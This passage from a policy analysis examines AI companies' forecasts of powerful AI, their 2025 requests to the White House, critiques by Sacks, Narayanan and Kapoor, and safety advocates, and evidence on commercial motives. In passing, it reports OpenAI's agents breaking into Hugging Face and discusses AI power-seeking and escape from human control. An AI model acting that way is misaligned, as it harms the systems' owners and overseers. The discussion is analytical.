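A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's own revenue was running at $7 billion a year, too high to qualify for it. Amodei added that harming startups would make no sense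 for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them used Claude, and that the company had given up revenue by restricting sales to firms under Chinese control.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim about startups. The point about customers is weaker, because startups that train their own models instead of building on Claude are competitors.

Sacks's charge also fits Amodei's later proposals better than it fits SB 53. A company can publish its safety protocols without waiting for approval, but a power to block dangerous models, which Amodei called for in June 2026, could create the queue that Sacks feared. Amodei answered that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Kahn thought Sacks had offered a false choice. San Francisco's restaurants must follow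 food safety rules, which are probably easier for big chains, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants.

### Slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute a month after the deadline for the companies' letters. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually. Researchers first invent a method, companies then turn it into products, and people and organisations slowly adopt the products and change how they work. Each stage can only happen so fast, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if the models improve quickly.

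Narayanan explained the slowest stage using the example of factories switching from steam to electricity, in a July 2026 talk to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* In steam-powered factories, one engine drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with electric power, which didn't work well. The gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged whole factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers.

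He saw the same pattern in software. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest was deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI cut coding time to zero and left the rest unchanged, the job would still take two-thirds as long, and each engineer would produce only 1.5 times as much.

Reliability is another obstacle. An AI agent that scores 70% on a test might do the same 70% of the tasks correctly every time, so a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. The usual tests don't distinguish between these two cases. Narayanan's team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

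Narayanan's view implies that no single laboratory result will give a country the economic benefits of AI, and he strongly disagreed with people who advocate a race to AGI. His position challenges both Amodei's case for a short American lead and Lehane's warnings about 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to focus on reducing uncertainty and on *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whenever it comes. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

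Narayanan and Kapoor did not change their minds after the advances of 2026. In September 2025 they had written in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that readers who felt vindicated by disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 might have misunderstood the thesis. The thesis concerns how society absorbs AI, so a weak model does not confirm it, and by the same reasoning a strong one does not refute it. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expected AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They called resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

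They also accused many AI chief executives of *technological determinism*, here the belief that superintelligence will overcome every organisational and legal obstacle. Their example was a prediction, linked to *Machines of Loving Grace*, that the next few years will bring a century's progress. That is a little unfair to Amodei, who allowed up to ten years for this progress after powerful AI arrives. He also suggested that governments might have to approve drugs faster, and Kapoor and colleagues likewise want to speed up drug testing.

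Narayanan and Kapoor have a stake in the argument too. They are turning their essay into a book, and the November article announced STABL, a research organisation they were founding with Rishi Bommasani, based on much the same ideas.

Clark, who represents the companies' side, argued on his website that nobody can treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects, and that his critics risk leaving society able only to react. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, attributes that essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking, which is not in itself an argument against the essay.

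Misuse is a better objection, because a criminal can use a dangerous model on the day it appears, however slowly hospitals buy AI. Slow adoption also did not prevent OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this is why they recommend resilience, since better defences work against any attacker. But defences take time to build, so officials would still want to know roughly when the most dangerous models will arrive.

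The other main objection is that AI might improve itself until the obstacles no longer hold it back. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote after the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI.

Narayanan had replied to this kind of argument in July. He thought self-improvement might improve qualities that developers can measure, such as speed and efficiency, but doubted that it would produce creativity, which they can't measure. Even a superintelligent system would have to wait for clinical trials, which often last 10 to 15 years. He also said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great human feats of connecting unrelated fields. The Riemann proof makes that last claim hard to maintain, at least for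 mathematics. It does less to weaken his distinction between what can and can't be measured, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

Narayanan's team has tried to test directly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. The team gave agents a few thousand dollars and a problem that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, so the agents could not find the answer online and people who had studied the problem for months could judge the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports early evidence from two case studies, and Kapoor and colleagues wrote that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the agents' papers. Two cases are a small sample, and the team plans to repeat the test as models improve.

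Unger and Narayanan (2026) added in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that companies can choose whether to build AI to replace workers entirely or to make teams of people and AI more productive. A forecast of full automation is therefore partly a statement of the industry's plans.

### Too little for a country of geniuses

Anthropic's letter disappointed some people who agreed with the company that AI is dangerous. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one reader of Anthropic's summary complained that the proposals dealt with misuse and beating China but left out accidents. The reader wanted Anthropic to say that AI could do harm without anyone malicious involved, and that preventing this would require companies to change what they build as well as test it afterwards. The reader gave the example of cars, which have seat belts and speed limits.

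The complaint is slightly too sweeping, because Anthropic did propose a study of security for highly autonomous models. But if developers can't be sure that Amodei's "country of geniuses" will do what they intend, a test might reveal the danger without removing it. Anthropic did not ask for any limit on building such systems, and it wanted mandatory tests only if evidence of serious risks emerged.

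Anthropic's own forecast makes it hard to defend rules that wait for evidence, because such rules work only if the evidence arrives well before the danger. By Amodei's account, the evidence had arrived by June 2026, roughly six months before the earliest date Anthropic's letter gave for powerful AI. That left little time for Congress to pass a law and for officials to set up the testing.

Mowshowitz made a related criticism of *The Adolescence of Technology* in early 2026. He agreed with much of the essay but thought its proposals fell far short of its warnings. Amodei described AI systems that might escape human control, yet he did not discuss how governments could acquire the ability to slow AI development if they needed to. Mowshowitz also objected that the AI systems in Amodei's "country of geniuses" seemed to stay at the level of geniuses. They would presumably build something smarter,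 and measures that worked on the first systems might fail on their successors.

How much policy should demand depends partly on how likely advanced AI is to seek power. Amodei argued that pessimists assume an AI in single-minded pursuit of one narrow goal, whereas real models absorb many humanlike motives from human writing. Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because an AI that wants both paperclips and staples still has reason to take all the resources it can. Mowshowitz expected models to lose their humanlike complexity as they become more capable. Nobody can check that prediction yet, while Amodei's evidence comes from models that researchers can study.

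Anthropic's defenders gave political reasons for its restraint. The letter also left out carbon emissions, and one forum reader guessed that mentioning them to the Trump administration would have achieved nothing and might have endangered the safety requests. Amodei gave a similar explanation in June 2026 for having asked for so little. Mowshowitz had already objected that a company can be so restrained that nobody hears the warning.

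Both companies have since moved closer to these critics by calling for mandatory safety rules. Yudkowsky has grown more alarmed. He compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is short of weapons grade, though the same process might soon enrich it further.

### Which criticisms fit together

A person can believe both that forecasts serve the companies and that institutions adopt AI slowly. A company that needs investment has a reason to exaggerate how soon its products will change the economy, and AI Now cited Narayanan and Kapoor to support its case. But AI Now differs from them on the technology. It described existing models as shallow, whereas Narayanan said in July that he and Kapoor were "not AI skeptics". The Riemann proof therefore weakens AI Now's case more than Narayanan and Kapoor's.

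AI Now and Sacks both argue that companies use forecasts for their own ends, but they disagree about how. AI Now says companies talk about AGI to win public support and keep regulators away, as OpenAI hoped to do when it asked for relief from state laws. Sacks says they do it to bring in regulators who will burden their rivals. Both could be true of different companies, or of one company making different requests. The remedies still conflict, since AI Now wants the government to control the companies more tightly and Sacks wants it to leave them alone.

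Safety advocates can share other critics' suspicion of the companies' motives, because a company that sells AI has an obvious reason to ask for mild rules. But they cannot accept AI Now's view that warnings of catastrophe mainly help to sell the technology. A company that backed their demand for strict limits on what anyone may build would also look even more like it was trying to shut out competitors, as Sacks charges.

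Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most directly with the safety advocates. Resilience will not be enough if superintelligence can overcome any institutional obstacle, but if it can't, drastic limits would do harm for little benefit. Kapoor and colleagues observed that some of the industry's strongest critics share its chief executives' belief in an all-powerful technology, but they take AI self-improvement seriously enough to keep testing for it. Agents that produced good open-ended research would be evidence for the safety advocates' position.

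## Which demands depend on a near date

Google sent its letter to the White House on the same day as OpenAI and asked for much of the same help, but didn't say when AGI would arrive. Other large companies also made requests without a forecast. Comparing these companies' requests with those of Anthropic and OpenAI helps show which demands make sense only if powerful AI is close.

### The same requests without a forecast

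Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions AGI once in twelve pages. Google wrote that rapid advances, "including progress toward Artificial General Intelligence", showed that the government needed to do more for American leadership and national security, but it gave no year for AGI. The sentence introduces a proposal for testing the most capable models. Google's requests on electricity, copyright and state laws don't mention AGI.

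Google defended those requests by pointing to ordinary business problems. It expected electricity shortages to be the main obstacle to building more data centres, so it wanted faster permits and more transmission lines. It wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models because differing state rules would slow development. It argued that fair use spares developers long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners. It also complained that the AI Diffusion Rule placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies, which include Google.

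In a February 2025 blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also objected to the diffusion rule. He asked the administration to abolish the caps on chip sales to tier 2 countries but keep the rule's security standards for data centres. He argued that customers in countries such as Poland and India could no longer be sure of getting enough American computing power and would turn to China. He compared this to the spread of Chinese 5G equipment a decade earlier. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, but the caps threatened its plans to build data centres abroad.

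Meta mainly wanted to keep releasing its Llama models for anyone to download. It told the White House that export controls on open models would take the United States "out of that race" and let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Meta also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use, although such an order would not bind the courts. Platformer's columnist, whose boyfriend works at Anthropic, thought Meta and OpenAI were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became well known.

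Amazon asked for faster approval of nuclear power projects, upgraded transmission lines and more worker training, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. It also wanted federal agencies to replace their own data centres with cloud services, which Amazon sells.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) spoke for the startups it invests in, which it calls "Little Tech". In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) asked the government to punish people who use AI to break the law rather than regulate the development of models. They wanted the federal government to lead in regulating AI models, with states limited to policing harmful conduct within their borders. They also proposed a National AI Competitiveness Institute to give startups and researchers computing power, data and tools for evaluating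 models.

Neither Smith's post nor the Andreessen Horowitz summary gives a date for AGI. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School study, is the fullest comparison of the responses. None of the passages it quotes from the letters of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz gives a date either.

The table below sets these companies beside Anthropic and OpenAI. A dash means that the published comparisons mention no specific request by that company.

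| Company | Claim about time | Chip controls | Energy | Testing | Preemption | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | Tighter, including the H20 | 50 gigawatts by 2027 | By government; compulsory if evidence of serious risk emerges | — | — |
| OpenAI | AGI approaching, no year | No caps for most countries; China cut off | New transmission law, faster permits | Voluntary, in return for relief from state laws | Yes | Fair use |
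| Google | "Progress toward" AGI, no year | "Balanced"; critical of the diffusion rule | Faster permits, more transmission | Voluntary, led by the Commerce Department | Yes | Fair use |
| Microsoft | None in Smith's post | End the caps, keep the security standards | Modern grid, data centre permits | More resources for NIST's work on standards | — | Access to publicly funded data |
| Meta | None in quoted passages | None on open models | — | — | Yes | Fair use by executive order |
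| Amazon | None in quoted passages | — | Nuclear power, transmission | Risk-based practices developed with agencies | Yes | — |
| Andreessen Horowitz | None in its summary | — | — | No burdensome rules on model development | Yes | Training is already legal |

Of these companies, only Anthropic attached a year to its forecast. It was also the only one of the four compared in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) that wanted the diffusion rule to set tighter limits on chip sales to tier 2 countries. The other three, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, wanted the rule changed so they could sell more freely to friendly countries.

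### If powerful AI came in 2040

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the White House that experts disagreed widely about how imminent the risks of advanced AI were. Its *Developing an AI Action Plan* therefore recommends policies "robust to a wide range of possible scenarios". One way to apply that advice is to ask how much of the case for each request would still hold if powerful AI arrived in 2040.

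Anthropic's target of 50 gigawatts by 2027 is the clearest example of a request with a deadline. But companies need electricity to serve customers as well as to build powerful AI. Google cited an estimate that AI data centres' demand for power would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026, or about 20 gigawatts a year. Anthropic's target works out at about 18 gigawatts a year for the United States alone. Google was therefore also planning for very fast growth, but it did not mention AGI in that part of its letter.

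Anthropic later attributed about half of the power to training and the rest to everyday use of the models, which suggests how much of the target depends on the forecast. If powerful AI were fifteen years away, companies might spend less on training. They would still need most of the power for everyday use if customers found the existing models worth paying for.

A distant date for powerful AI mainly weakens the case for haste. Faster permits cost the government little, and a power station that opens in 2027 should still be useful in 2040. But adding 50 gigawatts for a single industry in under three years could mean paying high prices for scarce turbines and making other customers wait. Both are much easier to justify if missing 2027 means losing a decisive lead.

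Chip policy depends even more on the date, because a later date can reverse the argument. Amodei's case for tight controls concerns the years before Huawei catches up, while Smith's case for looser controls gets stronger with time. If Huawei can't meet demand at home, as Amodei and Pottinger argued, a customer in Warsaw who can't rely on American chips will struggle to find a Chinese substitute by 2027. By 2040, though, that customer could have spent a decade building on Chinese equipment.

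In *Winning the AI Race*, his testimony to a Senate committee in May, Smith (2025) compared AI to electricity, machine tools and digital computing. Those technologies took decades to spread, so the comparison fits a long competition for customers better than a two-year race, though Smith didn't say how long he thought the contest would last.

Some requests about chip export controls make sense regardless of when powerful AI arrives. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all wanted the Commerce Department to have more resources for enforcement, and smuggling undermines export limits whether they are loose or strict. The government also didn't need a forecast to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, since its stated concern was that the chip might be used in a Chinese supercomputer.

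The case for government testing depends on when models become dangerous, which may be well before they match Nobel Prize winners in most fields. A model could help someone make a biological weapon without being able to prove new theorems. Google wanted the government to be able to evaluate frontier models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. It proposed voluntary tests and asked other countries to accept the results from a company's home government, so that developers could "test once, run everywhere". Avoiding repeated tests would save Google time and money whenever powerful AI arrives.

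A near date strengthens the case for compulsory tests and for hiring the testers quickly. If powerful AI were fifteen years away, the government could start with voluntary tests, learn which ones predict real harm and make those compulsory later. Anthropic's forecast left the government perhaps two years to do all of this.

Protection against theft is similar. Any company with valuable secrets wants to keep them. The General Catalyst Institute, which represents another venture capital firm, called protection against corporate espionage "critical" in a passage that Carvão and colleagues quote. Stopping a determined foreign government from stealing them is much harder and more expensive, and is worth the most if the next model or two could decide who leads, as Amodei believed.

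Some companies' requests make more sense if powerful AI is far away. Andreessen Horowitz's plan to punish harm after it happens works only if society can recover from the first serious cases. If AI improves slowly, courts and legislators can learn from frauds and small accidents before anything worse occurs. They might not have that chance if a model capable of helping with a biological attack appeared in 2027. When the firm dismissed rules on model development as a product of "speculative fear", it was also making a judgement about the future.

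Meta's case for open models has the same weakness. A company can't recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it. Releasing one is less risky if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, because the world has time to find and repair the damage. Meta also hopes that developers everywhere will build on American models, but this would take years to bring benefits, as would Smith's plan for chips.

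Google's requests on education depend on there being time to train people. It asked for investment in science and technology teaching from kindergarten through secondary school. A child who started school in 2025 would be about twenty, and done with secondary school, if powerful AI arrived in 2040, but only about seven if it arrived in 2027. Google and Amazon also both asked for investment in retraining adults, which takes less time.

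The demand for preemption hardly depends on a near date. PYMNTS lists Uber and JPMorgan Chase among the companies that wanted federal law to override state AI laws, and a ride-hailing company and a bank would have reason to dislike fifty sets of rules even without AGI. A near date can support either side. It makes any delay caused by conflicting state laws more damaging, but it also makes it riskier to remove those laws before Congress has replaced them, which was Amodei's objection to the ten-year moratorium.

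Demands about copyright depend even less on a near date. Andreessen Horowitz asked the Justice Department to tell courts hearing AI cases that training is "transformative", uses no more data than necessary and poses no risk to the market for the original work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*. American courts decide whether a use is fair by looking at its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work someone used and the effect on its market, and the arrival date of AGI is not one of these factors.

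The forecast of powerful AI within a few years helps companies argue that they have no time to negotiate licences for copyrighted work. Negotiations might delay some training if powerful AI is two years away, whereas fifteen years would give companies and publishers time to develop a market for licences. Platformer reported that more than 400 Hollywood stars told the White House that AI companies could negotiate with copyright holders "just as every other industry does".

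The demand for faster government purchasing doesn't depend on a forecast either. Google wanted agencies to accept one another's security approvals and to stop adding special requirements just because a product contains AI. These changes would help an agency buy mail-sorting software even if AI stopped improving.

A modest chance that powerful AI will arrive by 2027 can justify a cheap precaution, so an official doesn't have to choose between 2027 and 2040. As an invented example, suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if powerful AI arrived by 2027, but would otherwise achieve nothing. The measure is worth its cost if the chance of the early date is above 10%. If it would prevent only $2 billion of harm, the chance has to be above 50%.

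Redwood Research read the "could" in Anthropic's letter as perhaps a 25% chance. That is probably enough to justify a small government testing team, but it may not be enough to justify strict caps on chip sales to friendly countries, which reduce sales every year and annoy allies. The difference between "could" and "we expect" therefore matters a good deal for chip policy and very little for testing.

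### Anthropic as the exception on safety

Carvão and colleagues looked for broader patterns in the responses. They read 45 letters closely, from technology companies, investors, trade associations, universities and campaign groups. They also used a language model to sort all 10,068 published responses by type of sender and by outlook. There were six outlooks:

- *Accelerationists* want speed and light regulation.
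- *Responsible AI advocates* stress fairness, accountability and transparency.
- *Open AI innovators* favour openly available models and data.
- *Safety advocates* want to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI.
- *Public interest* respondents put rights and equal treatment first.
- *National security hawks* see AI as a strategic asset.

The model could give each comment two of these labels. It discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that read "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" Of the 9,583 left, 16 came from companies that Carvão and colleagues classed as Big Tech, 249 from smaller technology companies and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else, including individuals.

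To check the sorting, Carvão and colleagues compared the answers of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The answers matched about 99% of the time on the type of sender and about 85% on outlook. The researchers chose Gemini because it was much cheaper, added rules to the prompt for ambiguous cases and corrected a few mistakes by hand.

The 99% is less impressive than it sounds because the final prompt named all sixteen Big Tech companies. Agreement on outlook is also weaker evidence than accuracy would be, since two models can make the same mistake, and Carvão and colleagues did not report how often either model matched human readers. The counts are a reasonable guide to the overall mix of opinion, but the close reading matters more for any single company.

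Carvão and colleagues concluded that the industry mostly wanted few rules and that advocacy for safety was "largely absent", with Anthropic "a notable exception". They also classed the chipmaker Intel as a safety advocate, mainly for its proposals on secure hardware. They gave Anthropic a second label, national security hawk, because of its requests on chips.

That makes Anthropic a fairly modest exception. Carvão and colleagues describe it as an advocate of mandatory testing, but it wanted tests to become compulsory only if evidence of critical risks emerged. Platformer observed that Anthropic used the word "safety" only when naming the AI Safety Institute, and compared its talk of national security to the peanut butter used to hide a dog's pill. By Platformer's count, OpenAI and Google each used the word once and Meta never did. Counting one word is a crude measure, since Google also proposed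 security tests, but it shows how little any of the companies thought the administration wanted to hear about safety.

None of the six outlooks concerns timing. Carvão and colleagues placed OpenAI, which wrote that AGI was approaching, with Meta and Amazon among the accelerationists. They defined safety advocates partly by concern about "long-term" risks, although Anthropic expected serious risks within two to four years. The grouping suggests that believing AGI is near doesn't determine what a company will ask for, since OpenAI took it as a reason to remove obstacles while Anthropic took it as a reason to build defences as well.

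### What the letters cited

A forecast that could affect billions of dollars in chip sales needs good evidence, and the companies gave very little in their letters. Anthropic cited only its chief executive's essay and "current research trajectories". It gave the same date and repeated that phrase in a separate 2025 comment on the diffusion rule. OpenAI's scaling principles didn't produce a date. Officials would have found it easier to judge a forecast with a measured trend, a stated probability or a record of the company's earlier predictions.

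Google cited more outside sources, though for less ambitious claims. Its estimate of power demand came from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Google gave no source for its claim that the computing needed for training had doubled every six months. It used five footnotes, more than on any other subject, to support its complaint that the patent office grants too many patents by mistake. One of Google's sources put the error rate for software-related technologies at nearly 40%.

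Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* whether businesses cite less than other commenters on AI policy. They gathered 2,664 comments on 40 federal notices about AI, leaving out attachments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns. A language model extracted the sources that each comment cited. On documents the researchers had marked up by hand, the model found roughly 80 to 90% of the citations, and about 80% of what it extracted was correct.

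Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues adjusted for length. At equal length, trade associations, government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. The researchers estimate that a business comment of typical length cites about four sources, while a university comment cites nearly ten. Businesses relied mainly on websites, and cited 83% fewer research articles than websites.

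Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited far more laws and government documents than the businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that a company relies on its experience and reputation while its association makes the legal case. If so, a company's own letter may understate the evidence that its industry gives the government.

About half of business comments cited something by the commenter's own organisation, as Anthropic did with its chief executive's essay. Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other groups in this respect. 38 organisations, including universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all such citations. However, Anthropic's citation referred officials to one man's expectations rather than to results they could examine, such as those from a university's own experiment.

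Tran and colleagues did not examine what each citation was for, so more citations don't necessarily mean better evidence. A source they classed as a "website" could be a detailed technical report or a company's blog post. They also could not measure whether the sources influenced officials. They did not study timelines, so their results don't show whether companies support AGI forecasts less well than their other claims.

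## Whether commercial interest shaped the forecasts

People who say that AI companies forecast powerful AI to make money can mean three things. They may mean only that a company gains financially from its forecast, which can be true even if the forecast is honest. They may mean that this gain led the company to choose its date, or to make the date sound nearer or more certain than its executives believed. Or they may mean that the executives believed the date but accompanied the forecast with policy demands that suited their business.

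If a company stands to gain from its forecast, officials have reason to check the date it predicts for powerful AI, but the gain doesn't make the date wrong. If commercial interest skewed the date, officials should give it less weight. If that interest shaped only the company's policy requests, they can accept the date and still refuse the requests.

Outsiders have little direct evidence of what executives privately believed in March 2025. They can compare what the companies told different audiences, track how the forecast dates changed over time, look for positions that went against the companies' interests, and consult forecasters who had less to gain commercially.

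### The money

The companies gained financially, because investors paid for what AI might become. Three days before sending its letter, Anthropic announced that it had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round at the end of the same month.

By late 2026 the sums were far larger. On 26 October Anthropic published its S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) counted more than $530 billion in computing commitments over the next eight to ten years, including about $115 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly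 $800 billion.

Spread over ten years, the $800 billion of computing Anthropic has ordered comes to $80 billion a year. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. It has $131 billion in hand, so it is in no immediate trouble, but its revenue must keep growing to pay for the computing. That requires customers to want much more AI, though not necessarily AI that matches Nobel Prize winners.

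The companies' chip commitments are ambiguous evidence of what their executives believe. Executives who sincerely expected powerful AI by 2027 would reserve all the chips they could, but doing so would also give them a strong reason not to change their minds.

The table adds figures from lobbying disclosures and from announcements by the companies and the political groups.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
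|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying, 2024 | $720,000 | $1.76 million |
| Federal lobbying, 2025 | About $3 million | About $3 million |
| Political committees | $20 million to Public First Action, which favours AI safety rules | Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, which opposes many state AI rules and began with over $100 million |
| Defence contracts, 2025 | Up to $200 million | Up to $200 million |
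| Computing commitments | Roughly $800 billion (October 2026) | About $1.4 trillion (Altman's figure, November 2025) |

The companies spend far less on lobbying than on computing. The political donations are more revealing. Anthropic and the president of OpenAI funded opposing sides of the debate over state AI laws even though both companies expected AI to transform the world soon, so their forecasts didn't determine which side they took.

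Companies also influence officials by explaining the technology to them. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people, including Amodei, testified for a total of 15 hours. Most witnesses came from the technology industry. Leach found that they used accounts of AI's past and future to argue for some kinds of regulation and to make others look infeasible or even anti-American. The study helps show what companies gain by telling officials about the future, but one can't tell from transcripts whether witnesses believed their own testimony.

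### What each audience heard

If a company gave the White House one date and its investors another, it probably adjusted at least one of them to suit the audience. Matching dates are weaker evidence of honesty, since a company can repeat the same exaggeration to everyone.

Anthropic gave investors, the public and the White House fairly similar dates. In spring 2023, it told prospective investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", according to a pitch deck that TechCrunch obtained. In February 2025, after an international AI summit in Paris, it said publicly that AI would resemble a country of geniuses "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". A month later it gave the White House the same early date of 2026 or 2027.

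Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI "will" arrive during Trump's administration, which ends in January 2029. That is nearly two years earlier than the previous outer limit of the end of 2030, and "will" is firmer than "almost certainly". Amodei and Pottinger had also stressed the four years of Trump's term, and Altman reportedly told Trump that AGI would come within it. The executives seem to have fitted a range they already held to a president's interest in what happens during his term, and in Anthropic's letter this made the forecast stronger. This is modest evidence that the company shaded its forecast, though it bears only on how sure the company sounded and not on the early date.

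Altman gave OpenAI's investors and the public much the same forecast. According to the blog paulkuo-tw.pages.dev, he told attendees at a summit run by the venture capital firm Sequoia in May 2025 to expect AI assistants that year, AI in research in 2026 and AI in the physical world in 2027. In June he published nearly the same sequence in *The Gentle Singularity*.

Altman's messages in January 2025 are harder to reconcile. Three days after his call with Trump, he was trying to calm online rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). He didn't contradict himself, since forecasting AGI within four years is compatible with saying it doesn't exist yet. But in the same week, he was encouraging the president's excitement and discouraging the public's.

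Less is known about what the companies told their staff. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He argued that taking money from these governments was different from giving them control of chips and data centres, which Anthropic had warned the White House against. The memo shows that the need for capital changed what Anthropic was willing to do, but it doesn't suggest that Amodei privately expected powerful AI at a different date.

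Anthropic's S-1 is a useful comparison because investors can sue over false statements in it. US law gives many company forecasts some protection from such suits, but not those made in an initial public offering, so lawyers have good reason to keep an unprovable date out. Anthropic still told investors that AI would change the world economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026). By Mowshowitz's reading, it also described a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI build better AI, and said it would lose to rivals if it failed. None of the ten main points that Mowshowitz drew from the filing is a date for powerful AI. Even if the filing contains no date, we could infer little from that about what Anthropic believes, given the legal risk.

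The warnings in the S-1 are unusually stark. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from one catastrophe. The risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). On 2 November Anthropic filed an amended version with its third-quarter results.

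The length of the risk disclosures is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company that has disclosed a risk is harder to sue over it. Their tone is more informative. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic mentioned that danger only briefly in the filing and tried to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic was calmer with investors than with the public. That would count against the view that it talks about catastrophe to sell shares, but it would also show that Anthropic adjusts its emphasis to its audience.

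### How the dates moved

An honest forecast should change when technical results are surprising, while one meant to help raise money might grow bolder before each funding round. The first table tracks Amodei's forecasts, including those from an early 2026 podcast interview summarised in The VC Corner's *Dario Amodei Says AGI Is 1-3 Years Away. Here's His Full Breakdown*.

| When | What Amodei forecast | Implied date | Money and politics at the time |
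|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI that talks like a well-educated person | Could be 2025 or 2026 | Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion a month later |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest, perhaps much later | Election weeks away |
| January 2025 | AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners | "Likely" by 2027 | Trump about to take office; funding round closed in March |
| March 2025 | AI as good as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | March 2027 to March 2029 | Letter to the White House |
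| January 2026 | Powerful AI | "A decent chance" by January 2028 | $30 billion round closed in February |
| Early 2026 | AGI | 2027 to 2029 | Same round |
| June 2026 | Powerful AI, if scaling laws hold | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Filed confidentially to sell shares |

Amodei's 2023 and March 2025 forecasts were for different levels of AI, so the second didn't simply postpone the first. In 2023 he gave two or three years for an AI that seems educated in conversation, and in March 2025 he gave two to four years for one that matches Nobel Prize winners. Sceptics have complained that his AGI is always two or three years away, but his date hardly moved between March 2025 and June 2026, so the wait shortened.

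His confidence rose most between October 2024 and January 2025. In that period, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that did far better than earlier ones on hard mathematics and coding tests, Trump won the election, and Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic. Any of the three could explain the change, and the timing doesn't show which one did.

In January 2026, when Anthropic was about to close a $30 billion funding round, Amodei hedged more in *The Adolescence of Technology* than he had a year earlier. That counts against the idea that he makes his forecasts sound more certain when he needs money. Journalists sometimes remove his hedges. Fortune (2026) reported the essay as saying that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, but he had written that it could.

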